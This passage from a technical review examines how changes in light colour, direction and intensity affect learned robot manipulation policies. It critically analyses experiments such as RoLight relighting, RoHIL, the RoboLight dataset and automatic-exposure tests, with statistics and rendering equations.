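where $S$ is a policy's success rate under the new light and $S_0$ the rate of the cropping-only policy under the original light. A gap of 0.35 for the nut in dim light, for example, means a success rate of 0.85 × 0.65, or 55%. The 8% for reaching the pear under the side lamp comes from a published gap of 0.92, which doesn't match a whole number of successes in 20 attempts.

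In the dim room, the cropping-only policy reached the object in 39 of 40 attempts and completed 21, compared with 29 under the original light. That drop could just about be due to chance. Under the side lamp, the policy never reached the object in 40 attempts, so its true completion rate there is very likely below 9%. The difference between 21 completions in the dim room and none under the side lamp is too large to be due to chance.

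The policy tolerated a darker room, but the images it received may not have been much darker if the camera adjusted its exposure automatically. Such an adjustment can compensate for dim light but can't remove shadows.

The contrast doesn't isolate the direction of the light either, because a side lamp can also change how much light reaches the objects. The pure red light came from the side too, and at high intensity, so the policy's complete failure under it could have come from the new colour, the new direction or the intensity.

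When the cropping-only policy failed, the arm often made only the second half of the demonstrated movement, going straight to the plate or peg without touching the pear or nut. Apparently the new light disrupted whatever the image network had learned to use for locating the object.

### What colour jitter changed

Colour jitter helped the arm reach the object. Outside the dim room, the policy trained with jitter reached it in 46 of 200 attempts, compared with 7 of 200 for the policy trained with cropping alone. Of those 46 attempts, 19 were under the blue regional highlight. However, the policy trained with jitter completed the task in none of its 200 attempts.

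Under pure colours, it reached the pear only in red light and the nut mostly in blue. Jin, Wang and colleagues suggest that the colour shifts used in training caused these preferences. A lamp that matches the object's colour can also make the object hard to see against a pale surface, as in RoboLight's cube-stacking task. This could explain why it never reached the green pear under green light, but the policy trained on relit demonstrations reached the pear every time in that light.

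In the dim room, the policy trained with jitter had a 10% completion rate for the pear, compared with 50% for the cropping-only policy. The researchers tested only the cropping-only policy under the original light, so jitter may have made the pear task harder under any light. Even so, jitter did not protect completion of the full task against a side lamp. It changes the whole image at once, so it cannot darken one side of a pear while brightening the other.

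### What a single-colour lamp removes

A pure red lamp leaves the green and blue channels almost empty, so each pixel carries roughly one useful number instead of three.

That number depends on both colour and shading. Suppose a grey surface reflects 40% of all light and stands in full light, while an orange surface reflects 80% of red, 30% of green and 10% of blue and receives half as much light. Under white light, their red, green and blue signals are (0.4, 0.4, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.15, 0.05), which are easy to tell apart. Under red light, both become (0.4, 0, 0), so a policy cannot distinguish the grey surface from the orange one in partial shadow using the pixel alone.

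White balance cannot recover the information missing from the empty channels, and a camera may leave much of a strong tint in the image. *Unsupervised Learning for Color Constancy* (2017) notes that fully correcting a highly saturated light can make colours look washed out, and that Canon cameras restrict their estimates to commonly observed light colours. If the lamp is bright enough to clip the red channel, the image also loses detail in the only channel that still had any.

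However, lost information explains only part of the failures in this experiment. Under the three pure colours, the policy trained on relit demonstrations reached the object in 106 of 120 attempts, so the images still contained enough information to locate a pear or nut roughly. The cropping-only policy failed mainly because such images were unfamiliar. The relit policy completed the task in only 3 of the 120 attempts. Missing detail may have mattered more there, since grasping a nut by its handle and fitting it onto a peg take more precision than reaching it. Coloured light would cause more difficulty in a task that depends on telling colours apart than in either of these.

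### Relighting the demonstrations

RoLight produces new training images by estimating what a recorded scene is made of and then rendering it under another light. It starts with the first frame of a demonstration. A pretrained network estimates five properties at each pixel:

- albedo;
- roughness, which determines how widely a highlight spreads;
- a metallic value, which is high for surfaces that reflect like metal;
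- the surface normal, meaning the direction the surface faces;
- depth, the distance from the camera.

This step comes from Wang, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Materialist*. A single photograph does not determine the five properties, because a dark patch could be dark paint in bright light or pale paint in shadow, and infinitely many combinations reproduce the same picture. The method therefore treats the network's estimates as a starting point. It renders the scene from them, compares the result with the photograph and adjusts the estimates to minimise

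$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{re}} + \delta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}}$$

The first term measures the difference between the rendered frame and the real one. The second, weighted by $\delta$, penalises estimates that move far from the network's original ones.

RoLight then renders the frame under a new environment map, an image that records the light arriving from every direction:

$$I^*(x) = \int_\Omega M(x,\omega)\,E(\omega)\,\big(\omega\cdot n(x)\big)\,d\omega$$

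Here $E(\omega)$ is the light from direction $\omega$, $M$ describes how the surface reflects it towards the camera, $n$ is the surface normal and $\Omega$ is the half-sphere of directions above the surface. Unlike colour jitter, relighting this way brightens the side of an object that faces the lamp and moves the highlight to match the object's roughness. The simplified equation has no term for light blocked by other objects, so it omits the cast shadows that *Materialist*'s own renderer traces.

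Rendering each frame separately could make the light flicker, so a video model takes the relit first frame and the original video and outputs a relit video. The recorded movements and joint positions do not change.

The standard version of this model, Stable Video Diffusion, gave robot scenes a cartoonish look. Jin, Wang and colleagues therefore trained it further, first on simulated Factor World videos that showed the same movements under 30 settings of ambient and diffuse light, and then on real robot videos with altered brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, using the unaltered videos as targets. Neither set appears to include a lamp that changes position, which may have left the model weaker at maintaining directional light throughout a video.

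#### The comparison with IC-Light

The researchers used IC-Light as a baseline, an image-editing model that changes the light in a picture according to a text description. Zhang, Rao and Agrawala (2025) trained it on more than 10 million images in *Scaling In-the-Wild Training for Diffusion-Based Illumination Harmonization and Editing*. To stop it from altering the objects, they required its outputs to be consistent with the additivity of light, which RoboLight also relies on.

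Jin, Wang and colleagues relit ten recordings, 600 frames in total, with RoLight and IC-Light and compared the results with real recordings of the same movements under a blue LED at the side. RoLight's images were closer to the real ones and more consistent from frame to frame. The researchers attribute this partly to IC-Light's separation of foreground and background, which suits portraits better than robot scenes.

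RoLight had more information about the lighting than IC-Light. It used an environment map estimated from the real blue-lit recordings, while IC-Light received only the words "blue LED light", which do not specify the lamp's position. IC-Light also processed each frame separately, which put it at a disadvantage in any test of consistency over time.

### How much the relit demonstrations helped

For each task, the researchers relit 10 of the 200 demonstrations under six environment maps and added the 60 relit recordings to the training data. Across the six test lights, they report a generalization gap that was on average 40.1 points smaller than with cropping alone. Most of the improvement came from reaching the object. The success rate for that step rose by about 66 points, compared with 11 points for completing the task.

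The completion rate, which matters more when the task has to be finished, rose only from 9% to 20%. Outside the dim room, the relit policy completed 24 of 200 attempts, and the other two policies completed none. Of those 24 completions, 17 involved the nut under the side and regional lights.

Under the side lamp, the relit policy reached the nut in 18 of 20 attempts but the pear in only one or two, plausibly because a curved, glossy pear changes appearance more than a dark nut when the lamp moves. Jin, Wang and colleagues found a related problem under the bright red light, where the real pear and plate showed strong reflections that were missing from the relit images. In many failures, the arm hovered just above the object with the gripper open and never tried to pick it up.

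They attribute the mismatch largely to the environment maps, which had only 32 by 16 pixels. Each pixel covers about 11 degrees in each direction, so the map spreads the light of a small, intense lamp over a wider area. The relit images had mostly diffuse light and weaker side shadows than the real recordings. The method was thus least accurate for strong directional light, under which the unmodified policy had failed completely.

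The relit policy trained with six environment maps that approximated the six test lights, an advantage the cropping and jitter policies did not have. Its gain is therefore not a measure of general robustness. Training a policy on five of the lights and testing it on the sixth would have given better evidence of whether it could handle an unknown lamp.

A smaller experiment suggests that matching the relit demonstrations to the test light was important. The researchers measured how often the arm reached the nut under red light, with ten attempts per setting. It never reached the nut without relit data. Adding demonstrations relit in red immediately raised the rate, but performance fell when they added too many other colours. Increasing the number of relit demonstrations from 10 to 100 made little difference. Jin, Wang and colleagues describe the method as a way to adapt to the light currently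 observed, and leave a policy that works under any light to future work.

A policy may gain some tolerance to new lighting without training on simulated versions of it. *RoboAug* (2026) tested ten tasks on two kinds of robot under 20 unfamiliar lighting conditions, including strong shadows and changing light. Its training method varied the backgrounds and added an objective that contrasts image regions, but did not synthesise any lighting. On one task, opening a pot with corn in it, the policy succeeded in 75% of attempts, compared with 30% for GenAug, an earlier augmentation method. Both methods used altered images, so this result doesn't show how much either improved on training on unaltered images.

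### RoHIL: relighting without forgetting the original light

In *RoHIL*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) applied relighting to policies trained by reinforcement learning, in which a robot improves through practice and rewards. They started from HIL-SERL, in which a person corrects the robot while it practises. HIL-SERL policies work almost perfectly at the workstation where they were trained but can fail a few metres away, where lamps and windows light the scene differently.

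RoHIL relights the recorded practice under four environment maps using DiffusionRenderer, a video model that processes whole recordings, and keeps the original movements and rewards. Processing 8,000 steps from one camera took almost seven hours. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues also tried IC-Light and four other tools, but rejected them after pilot tests on indoor robot scenes. Wang, Tran and colleagues report that *Materialist* produces more accurate shadows than DiffusionRenderer, so cast shadows may be a weak point of RoHIL's training images.

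The policy then trains for another 15,000 steps without using the robot. Training only on relit images can make it forget how to work under the original light, and RoHIL has two safeguards against this. Half of each training batch consists of human demonstrations under original and new light. In the other half, 75% of the data is the policy's own practice under the original light, including its failures. RoHIL also adds two penalties, calculated on the human demonstrations:

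$$0.2\,\rho(t)\,\lVert\phi(o)-\phi_0(o)\rVert^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.1\,\rho(t)\,\lVert\mu(s)-\mu_0(s)\rVert^2$$

The first keeps the image features $\phi$ close to those of the original policy, $\phi_0$, and the second does the same for the average movement $\mu$. The factor $\rho(t)$ falls from 1 to 0.33 during training, which gives the policy more freedom to adapt towards the end.

The researchers tested four real tasks, with 60 attempts per method and task, at what they call a 60% illumination shift:

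| Method | Insert memory module | Insert USB plug | Wipe table | Flip circuit breaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 7% | 27% | 13% | 33% |
| ACT | 30% | 38% | 23% | 40% |
| HG-DAgger (imitation with human corrections) | 13% | 37% | 17% | 23% |
| HIL-SERL | 43% | 50% | 33% | 13% |
| IBRL (reinforcement learning aided by imitation) | 37% | 87% | 43% | 37% |
| RoHIL | 100% | 100% | 87% | 83% |

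RoHIL's lead is far too large to be chance, but relit images alone don't account for it. RoHIL has two safeguards, a larger share of practice under the original light and a set of penalties. On the USB task, further training with relit data but neither safeguard gave success rates of 57% under shifted light and 33% under the original light, each over 30 attempts. The extra original-light practice raised these to 67% and 77%, and adding the penalties raised both to 100%, again with 30 attempts per rate. The 57% is hardly better than the 50% HIL-SERL reached without relit data.

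The USB score is probably somewhat too high, because Zhang, Xiong and colleagues chose the 75% share after trying 21 values on that same task. The other three tasks are a fairer test of the setting. The comparison also lacks a policy trained with colour jitter, so the results don't show how much of the gain required realistic relighting.

The severity of the lighting changes is hard to judge because the paper defines the shift as a percentage deviation from the original workstation, without giving lux values or lamp angles. The ten test conditions are five environment maps, three spotlight arrangements and two changes in window light. The four maps used for training seem to come from the same list, so the test lights may have been less new to RoHIL than to the other methods.

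The HIL-SERL policies received only wrist-camera images and still failed in at least half of their attempts, so a wrist camera may not protect a policy from lighting changes, although Fei and colleagues suggested that the wrist view stays stable when the light changes. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues attribute the failures in the USB task to glare on the gripper's jaws, which are in the wrist camera's view.

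## RoboLight: colour, direction and intensity changed separately

For the RoboLight data set, Jin, Yang and colleagues built a rig that let them control the colour, direction and intensity of the light separately. They tested a diffusion policy under a shift in each, and measured how far from each object the gripper closed. The side-lamp test of Jin, Wang and colleagues did not isolate the direction of the light. The real-robot test in *Color Equivariant Representations Enable Illumination Robust Diffusion Policies* did not either, because it replaced the ceiling lights with two side lamps that were also dimmer.

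### An enclosed workspace with eight lamps

The robot works inside a frame about two metres long and just over one metre wide and high. Curtains around and above it keep out daylight and light from computer screens. Eight LED bulbs form an octagon around the table. The experimenters can set the colour and brightness of each bulb, and each supplies up to 320 lux at the centre of the frame. They measured the light before every recording session and used a colour chart to set the exposure and white balance. A fixed camera views the table from the side, and a second camera sits on the wrist of the seven-joint arm.

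To record a task, a person first guides the arm through it by hand. The robot then replays the movement under each light, running it backwards to reset the objects. If the replay is exact, the recordings of one movement differ only in lighting. But sometimes an object starts slightly out of place or the grasp varies slightly, and these errors build up, so the team had to inspect the recordings manually.

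| Task | What the robot does | Lighting conditions |
|---|---|---|
| RGB Stacking | Stacks a red, a green and a blue cube in that order | White (700 lux), red (172), green (335), blue (72), purple (95) |
| Donut Hanging | Hangs a dark ring on the nearest branch of a Y-shaped stand | Front (82 lux), rear (80), left (73), right (76), left and right (144), all four (330) |
| Sparkling Sorting | Puts three silver objects in a basket and leaves three black ones | 140, 700 and 1,400 lux |

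The data set has 2,800 real episodes, 200 under each of the 14 conditions. Because of the replays, the episodes contain only about 200 different movements per task.

Each task should be especially sensitive to one attribute of the light. Coloured light can hide the cubes. The ring and its stand are dark, so overall brightness matters less, but they cast strong shadows that could mislead a policy about where to grasp or hang the ring. In the sorting task, the silver objects have matte, glossy and metallic finishes whose appearance changes strongly with the light level, while the matte black objects hardly change.

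The conditions separate direction better than colour. The four single-lamp conditions for the ring are within 12% of each other in lux, so comparing them isolates direction. The coloured lights range from 72 to 335 lux, partly because lux weights light by the sensitivity of the human eye, which is much higher for green than for blue. A camera has different sensitivities, so equal lux values wouldn't mean equally bright images.

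### Why light from separate lamps adds up

An ordinary surface reflects a fixed share of the light that reaches it, and the light from one lamp doesn't affect the light from another. The sensor signal at each point $x$ under two lamps is therefore the sum of the signals under each:

$$I_{1+2}(x) = I_1(x) + I_2(x)$$

This property is called the linearity of light transport. It holds for shadows, highlights and light that bounces between objects, because the picture taken under each lamp already includes that lamp's contribution to all three.

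Haeberli (1992), in *Synthetic Lighting for Photography*, used the additivity of light to change the lighting in a photograph after taking it. He photographed a tabletop with two desk lamps, first with both lamps off, then with each lamp on alone. Subtracting the first picture, which records the ambient light, from each of the others leaves the light that each lamp contributed. To turn the white left lamp blue, Haeberli multiplied the red channel of its contribution by 0, the green by 0.45 and the blue by 1, then added the ambient light back. The method needs a motionless scene and accurately digitised pictures.

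RoboLight's light readings can be used to check whether its lighting adds linearly. The left and right lamps measure 73 and 76 lux separately, which sum to 149, and 144 lux together. The four lamps' separate readings sum to 311 lux, compared with 330 measured with all four on. The colour readings don't add up in this way, since red and blue sum to 244 lux but purple measured only 95. The bulbs presumably emit less red and blue when they produce both at once. That would be consistent with linearity, but it makes purple harder to synthesise from the red and blue recordings.

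The rule does not hold for ordinary image files because they are gamma-encoded. Suppose a point on the table gives a signal of 0.4 under the left lamp and lies in complete shadow under the right one. With both lamps on at half strength, the signal is 0.2, which the standard encoding turns into a pixel value of 124. Averaging the pixel values in the two image files, 170 and 0, gives 85, which is much too dark. The average is correct where both lamps light a surface equally, so the errors occur where the two images differ, such as in shadows and highlights. These areas matter most when the light changes direction.

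Automatic adjustments cause a similar problem. Magar, Hertz and colleagues (2025), in *LightLab*, trained an image model to change the lamps in a photograph, partly on 600 pairs of raw photographs of a scene with one lamp off and on. From each pair they computed new versions as

$$\alpha\,I_{\text{off}} + \gamma\,c\,(I_{\text{on}} - I_{\text{off}})$$

where $\alpha$ scales the ambient light, $\gamma$ scales the lamp and $c$ changes its colour. When they adjusted the brightness of each version separately for display, a lamp of increasing strength seemed to stay the same while the rest of the room grew darker. Adjusting the whole series with the same exposure settings removed the effect.

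Jin, Yang and colleagues therefore mix the raw 16-bit sensor data before applying noise reduction, lens correction, white balance, colour correction and gamma encoding. They describe this processing only for the fixed side camera.

### From 2,800 recordings to 196,000

A synthetic episode is a weighted average of two recordings of the same movement, computed frame by frame:

$$E_\lambda = \lambda E_1 + (1-\lambda)E_2$$

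Mixing 44% of a 1,400-lux recording with 56% of a 140-lux one, for example, gives the equivalent of 694 lux. The weight $\lambda$ changes in steps of 0.01. Red, green and blue form three pairs, the four directions form six, and the lowest and highest intensities form one. Each of these ten lighting pairs has 200 movements, which gives 2,000 pairs of recordings, and 98 mixtures of each pair of recordings make 196,000. The method depends on accurate replays, because an arm or cube slightly displaced in one recording would leave a double edge in the mixture.

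The synthetic episodes add no new movements or lamp positions. A mixture of the front and left recordings shows two fainter shadows, while a real lamp between those positions would cast a single shadow in a new direction. Smaller steps in $\lambda$ would produce more episodes but not change this. The mixtures also can't be brighter than the brighter of the two recordings. An equal mixture of left and right corresponds to about 75 lux, so it would need brightening to match the real condition with both lamps on.

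Jin, Yang and colleagues recorded the purple, left-and-right and 700-lux conditions to check the synthetic images against real light. For each task, they trained one diffusion policy on the real recordings and another on synthetic versions of the same light. Each policy then made 20 attempts under the real light.

| Task and light | Trained on real images | Trained on synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
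| RGB Stacking, purple | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Donut Hanging, left and right | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Sparkling Sorting, 700 lux | 0.35 | 0.25 |

The researchers call these results comparable and attribute the small differences to slight mismatches between the synthetic and the real light. Over all three tasks, the policies trained on real images succeeded in 40 of 60 attempts and those trained on synthetic images in 34. The 95% interval for this 10-point difference runs from about 7 points in favour of the synthetic images to 27 points in favour of the real ones, so the data are also consistent with the synthetic images being considerably worse.

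The check covers only one light at a time. It doesn't show whether training on a wide range of mixtures lets a policy work under a light that wasn't in its training data, which would be the main practical reason to produce 196,000 episodes.

### The policy test

The researchers next took the policies trained on real images and changed the lamps. The policies were standard diffusion policies with a convolutional image network, trained from scratch under a single light per task: purple for stacking, left and right lamps for the ring, and 700 lux for sorting. There were three shifts:

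- for colour, the blue value of the lamps fell by half;
- for direction, the lamps on the right side fell to half their strength;
- for intensity, all the lamps fell to half their strength.

Each policy attempted its task 20 times under each shift, for 180 attempts in total. For stacking, the paper reports the success rate at each cube and the average localization error, which is the distance between the object's true position and the position the policy predicted when the gripper closed. A diffusion policy outputs movements, not object positions, so the predicted position is presumably where the gripper closed.

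| Light | Red cube | Green cube | Blue cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.80, 11.83 mm | 0.70, 13.15 mm | 0.70, 5.96 mm |
| Colour shifted | 0.80, 15.62 mm | 0.40, 21.81 mm | 0.40, 12.89 mm |
| Direction shifted | 0.55, 26.89 mm | 0.30, 26.60 mm | 0.10, 15.19 mm |
| Intensity shifted | 0.50, 24.55 mm | 0.25, 18.98 mm | 0.20, 15.82 mm |

The blue cube goes on top, so its success rate is also the rate for the whole task. It fell from 0.70 to 0.40 under the colour shift, 0.20 under the intensity shift and 0.10 under the direction shift.

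#### Is direction worse than colour?

On the stacking task, the policy completed 8 of 20 attempts under the colour shift and 2 of 20 under the direction shift. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of such a gap if both shifts were equally harmful. In that case, the 10 successes would be spread at random over the 40 attempts, and the probability that 8 or more of them fall in the colour group is

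$$\frac{\binom{20}{8}\binom{20}{2}+\binom{20}{9}\binom{20}{1}+\binom{20}{10}\binom{20}{0}}{\binom{40}{10}} \approx 0.032$$

Counting equally large gaps the opposite way doubles this to about 0.065. The result weakly suggests that changing the light's direction is worse, but 0.065 is above the usual 0.05 threshold. This gap is also the largest of the three between shifts, and picking out the largest makes a chance result more likely.

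Compared with the reference light, the losses from the direction shift (p ≈ 0.0002) and the intensity shift (p ≈ 0.004) are clear, but the 30-point loss from the colour shift could plausibly be due to chance (p ≈ 0.11). The direction and intensity results differ by only two successes, too few to separate them at this sample size. Jin, Yang and colleagues warn that differences in the objects' starting positions may have influenced the results.

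The paper nevertheless describes colour as the shift with the most consistent drop across the three tasks. This is compatible with the stacking results, because consistency depends on how many tasks a shift affects, while the stacking rates measure the drop on one task. The paper shows the success rates for the ring and sorting tasks only in a bar chart. It names stacking as the task most sensitive to lighting, so a ranking based on stacking alone reflects only the most sensitive task.

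Changing the light's colour also lowered performance in the other two tasks, even though their objects are dark, silver or black and a policy doesn't need colour to tell them apart. The drop there more likely came from unfamiliar-looking images than from missing information. The sorting policy succeeded in only 35% of attempts before any shift, so it could lose no more than 35 percentage points.

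#### The shifts differ in size

Halving removes a different amount of light in each shift. Halving all the lamps removes half the light. Halving the blue value leaves red and green unchanged, so the purple light in the stacking task keeps all of its red. Halving the right-side lamps removes at most about a quarter of the light in the stacking task, assuming no more than four of the eight lamps count as right-side.

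In the relighting experiments of Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, the success of the comparison policies fell fairly steadily as the lighting differed more from the original, so a stronger colour shift in RoboLight might have reversed the order. A fairer test would vary each attribute over a range and compare the drops in success at points where the images had changed by the same amount.

Still, the direction shift reduced stacking success at least as much as the intensity shift while removing much less light, so dimming is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The test changed the light's direction by weakening the lamps on the right, without moving any lamp. This darkens the right-hand faces of the cubes. It also deepens the shadows cast by the left-hand lamps, because less light reaches them from the right, and makes the shadows cast by the right-hand lamps fainter. This is a milder change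 than putting a single lamp in a new place, but the policy still failed in 18 of 20 attempts.

The camera processing includes a white-balance step, and the paper doesn't report whether the team recalculated it for the shifted light. If they did, it would have cancelled part of the colour shift before the images reached the policy.

The results also come from one kind of policy with little training data. In *RoboLab*, generalist policies succeeded in 90 to 100% of simulated attempts at two basic tasks under moving shadows, different colour temperatures and a 500-fold range of intensity. Those tasks didn't require stacking cubes in a fixed order, and the policies had much broader training, so either difference could explain the gap. The drop from 70% to 20% after halving the light may not be typical of VLAs.

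### The gripper closes beside the object

In most failures under shifted light, the gripper closed without securing the cube, and the arm continued the stacking movement without it. The policy therefore still made the right kind of movement but aimed it at the wrong place. Averaged over the three cubes, the localization error rose from 10.3 mm under the reference light to 16.8 mm after the colour shift, 19.8 mm after the intensity shift and 22.9 mm after the direction shift.

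Jin, Yang and colleagues report that the errors correlate with the success rates and conclude that lighting mainly affects how well the policy locates objects. Across all 12 entries in the table, the correlation is weak (about −0.34), partly because the success rates are cumulative. An attempt that fails at the red cube also counts as a failure for the green and blue cubes, even if the gripper closes accurately on them. For each cube taken separately, the correlation is much stronger (−0.94 for red, −0.76 for green and −0.96 for blue), though each figure comes from only four lighting conditions.

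The pattern is clearer when each cube's success rate counts only the attempts that had succeeded up to that point. Where the average error was below 16 mm, the policy successfully handled 80 to 100% of the cubes it reached. The one exception came after the direction shift, when it stacked the blue cube in only two of six such attempts. Where the error was about 19 mm or more, it handled 50 to 55%, so errors of this size were often, but not always, enough to make it miss a cube.

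By the same calculation, the colour shift lowered success only at the green cube. The policy handled the red cube in 16 of 20 attempts, as often as before the shift. It failed at the green cube in half of those 16 attempts and stacked the blue cube in all eight that remained. The direction shift lowered success at every stage and increased the error for each cube by 9 to 15 mm.

Optics explains part of this. A red cube reflects mostly red light, which the colour shift did not change. A green cube reflects little of the red and blue that make up purple light, so it was already dark in the training images and probably hard to locate precisely. But the blue cube caused no failures, even though it should have dimmed the most when the blue light fell by half. With so few attempts at the later stages, chance may have contributed.

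How much an error matters depends on the task. Inserting a memory module, one of the tasks tested by Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, requires alignment to within a millimetre, so even the errors under RoboLight's reference light would be far too large. Handling cloth tolerates larger errors. In *HoMMI* (2026), a mobile robot that learns from human demonstrations succeeded at a laundry task in nine of ten attempts, both without added noise and with 10 mm of random noise added to its depth measurements, and in five of ten with 20 mm. The same robot succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts as the light fell from 4,300 to 810 lux. Depth noise partly averages out over many points, but an error in the gripper's position does not, so the millimetre values are only roughly comparable.

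*From a Single Demonstration to a General Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) gives more direct evidence that light can disturb localization. In one experiment, the robot took a reference picture at a target position, then used its camera to return there after the experimenters had turned on an external lamp. This tests finding a position separately from grasping or stacking. The alignment errors increased only slightly under the new light, and the paper credits the small size of the increase to training on altered images. During the task, the robot moves into contact with a puzzle board to reduce the remaining position error.

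RoboLight's stacking policy did not correct itself after a missed grasp. Demonstrations of successful stacking give a policy few examples of how to recover from one.

Jin, Yang and colleagues report how far the gripper was from the cube but not on which side, so the measurements don't show why the policy aimed at the wrong place. If the gripper had consistently closed towards the brighter side after the direction shift, that would suggest that the policy had mistaken shading or a shadow for the edge of the cube. Misses in all directions would suggest that the policy was generally less precise on unfamiliar images.

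## Automatic exposure: an 11.5-fold drop in room light that barely changed the images

In the RoboLight tests of Jin, Yang and colleagues, halving the lamps lowered a diffusion policy's success at stacking cubes from 70% to 20%. When Cowling cut the light in a room to less than a tenth of its original level, four policies together had one fewer success in 40 attempts. The images the policies received barely changed, most likely because the cameras made up for nearly all of the missing light.

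### Four policies at 519 and 45 lux

The experiment used an SO-101, a low-cost desktop arm with six joints, and two ordinary USB cameras, one fixed in front of the arm and one on its wrist. ACT, SmolVLA, Diffusion Policy and π0.5 all learned to put the green ball in the basket from the same 50 demonstrations, recorded at about 500 lux. On the first day, with the lights on, each policy made one attempt from each of ten fixed ball positions. The next day Cowling switched off the lights, screened the windows and repeated the attempts in the same order. The light on the workspace averaged 519 lux on the first day and 45 lux on the second.

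| Policy | Normal light | Low light | Change in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 | −10 | −45 to +29 |
| SmolVLA | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 | −10 | −42 to +24 |
| Diffusion Policy | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 | +10 | −28 to +45 |
| π0.5 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 | −36 to +36 |
| All four | 20 of 40 | 19 of 40 | −2.5 | −23 to +19 |

The policies did not differ significantly in their sensitivity to lighting (p = 0.86), but with ten attempts per cell, the test could have detected only a very large difference. SmolVLA's success rate in normal light was only 20%, so it could fall by at most 20 percentage points.

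From the pooled results, Cowling estimates a 2.4% probability that the average success rate fell by 20 points or more, and a 19% probability that it fell by 10 points or more. A large drop is unlikely, but a moderate one is possible.

The diffusion policy was accidentally run a second time in low light. The two low-light runs had the same outcome at six of the ten positions, and each matched the normal-light run at seven. Repeating the test in similar light therefore changed the individual outcomes about as much as changing the light did.

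### What the cameras delivered

Cowling measured every frame of the recorded video and compared it with 20 of the training recordings. Brightness is the average pixel value on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Measure | Camera | Training | Normal light | Low light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Front | 157.7 | 161.3 | 155.9 |
| Brightness | Wrist | 163.3 | 161.6 | 130.4 |
| Contrast | Front | 24.8 | 23.5 | 24.9 |
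| Contrast | Wrist | 40.3 | 34.3 | 31.6 |
| Saturation | Front | 0.110 | 0.162 | 0.103 |
| Saturation | Wrist | 0.113 | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| Blue relative to green | Front | 0.967 | 0.933 | 0.967 |
| Blue relative to green | Wrist | 0.991 | 0.981 | 0.994 |

Brightness fell by 3% on the front camera and 19% on the wrist camera. Because pixel values are gamma-encoded, the drop in linear light is larger than these figures suggest. Under the common approximation that linear light is proportional to the pixel value raised to the power 2.2, the low-light images had these fractions of the light in the normal ones:

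$$\left(\frac{155.9}{161.3}\right)^{2.2}\approx 0.93 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \left(\frac{130.4}{161.6}\right)^{2.2}\approx 0.62$$

In linear light, the front images were thus about 7% darker and the wrist images about 38% darker. Over the same two days, illuminance fell by a factor of 10.7 at the front camera and 10.2 at the wrist camera, so the front camera had to raise its exposure about 9.9-fold and the wrist camera about 6.4-fold. Without this adjustment, the average brightness of both views would have been roughly 55. These conversions are approximate because they apply the formula to an average rather than to each pixel.

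All four policies received front images as bright as those in training and wrist images that were only moderately darker, so the experiment doesn't show that any of them tolerates dark images. For the same reason, it can't show whether large-scale pretraining helps the VLAs handle dark images better than the diffusion policy.

Both cameras used a mode that keeps the aperture fixed and adjusts exposure mainly through the shutter time. As *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) explains, a slower shutter gives a brighter image but adds motion blur, and a higher sensor sensitivity can add noise. Cowling found no sign of extra blur. After correction for brightness, the wrist images were as sharp in low light as in normal light. The frame rate hardly changed, so the shutter time probably stayed below the 33 milliseconds that 30 frames per second allow. The noise level in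 the uncompressed frames the policies received is unknown, because the saved video was compressed, which removes most noise.

#### The normal-light images were further off in colour

The normal-light test matched the illuminance of the training recordings, but the low-light images were closer to the training images in colour. The front images were warmer and 47% more saturated than the training images in normal light, but had almost the same saturation and white balance as them in low light. The wrist images show the same pattern more weakly. In normal light, the wrist camera also recorded a bright reflection on the floor that is absent from the training and low-light frames.

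This weakens the comparison, because the policies might have succeeded more than 20 times in normal light if the images had looked like those in training. If the colour shift hurt performance on the first day and the darker wrist view hurt it on the second, the two effects could have cancelled out. The data contain no evidence of this, but ten attempts per policy are probably too few to reveal it.

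#### Other limits

Cowling never locked the exposure and didn't read the camera settings until after the low-light attempts, so we can only infer the role of automatic exposure from the images. The inference is strong because it is hard to see what else could have kept the front images so bright.

The light's colour and direction changed along with its level, and the two conditions ran on different days. One operator, who knew which condition was running, placed the ball and scored every attempt. None of the tests included hard shadows or light brighter than in training.

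### When the exposure stays fixed

*E-VLA* (Zhai, Shi and colleagues, 2026) ran a comparable test with the camera's gain fixed and its exposure locked at 10 milliseconds. It used a similar low-cost arm, the SO100, with a single wrist camera. The robot had to pick up an object and put it in a cup. Picking the object up counted for half credit, so the scores below are not strict success rates.

| Light in the test | SmolVLA, trained at 200 lux only | SmolVLA, trained at 40 to 200 lux | π0.5, trained at 40 to 200 lux |
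|---|---|---|---|
| 75 lux | 65% | 100% | 100% |
| 40 lux | 30% | 80% | 87.5% |
| 30 lux | 0% | 35% | 52.5% |
| 20 lux | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When Zhai and colleagues reduced the light fivefold, from 200 to 40 lux, the policy trained only at 200 lux scored 30%. The room light changed much less than in Cowling's test, but the images changed much more. Most pixels had values under 20 at 75 lux and below, while Cowling's front images had an average pixel value of 156 at 45 lux. Two papers could therefore report nearly the same illuminance when one tested policies on almost black images and the other on normally bright ones.

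The locked camera's images were already dark at 200 lux, with an average pixel value of only about 60, so they could not get much darker before losing detail. Artificially darkening and blurring most of the training images raised SmolVLA's average score over six light levels only from 47.9% to 51.7%. With added data from an event camera, which registers changes in brightness at each pixel, the policy scored 90% at 20 lux. The scene therefore still had enough contrast for the task, but the ordinary images no longer captured it.

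#### Changing the exposure setting

An older experiment varied the camera instead of the room. Davies, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Spatially Visual Perception for End-to-End Robotic Learning*, trained a diffusion policy with two cameras at an exposure setting of 120 and tested it at ten settings from 10 to 170, with 20 to 50 attempts at each. These are some of the success rates:

| Exposure setting | Stack three coloured cups | Pick small cube | Pick big cube |
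|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0% | 0% | 31% |
| 80 | 0% | 0% | 67% |
| 100 | 97% | 66% | 100% |
| 120 (training) | 75% | 78% | 59% |
| 140 | 40% | 100% | 45% |
| 170 | 0% | 90% | 32% |

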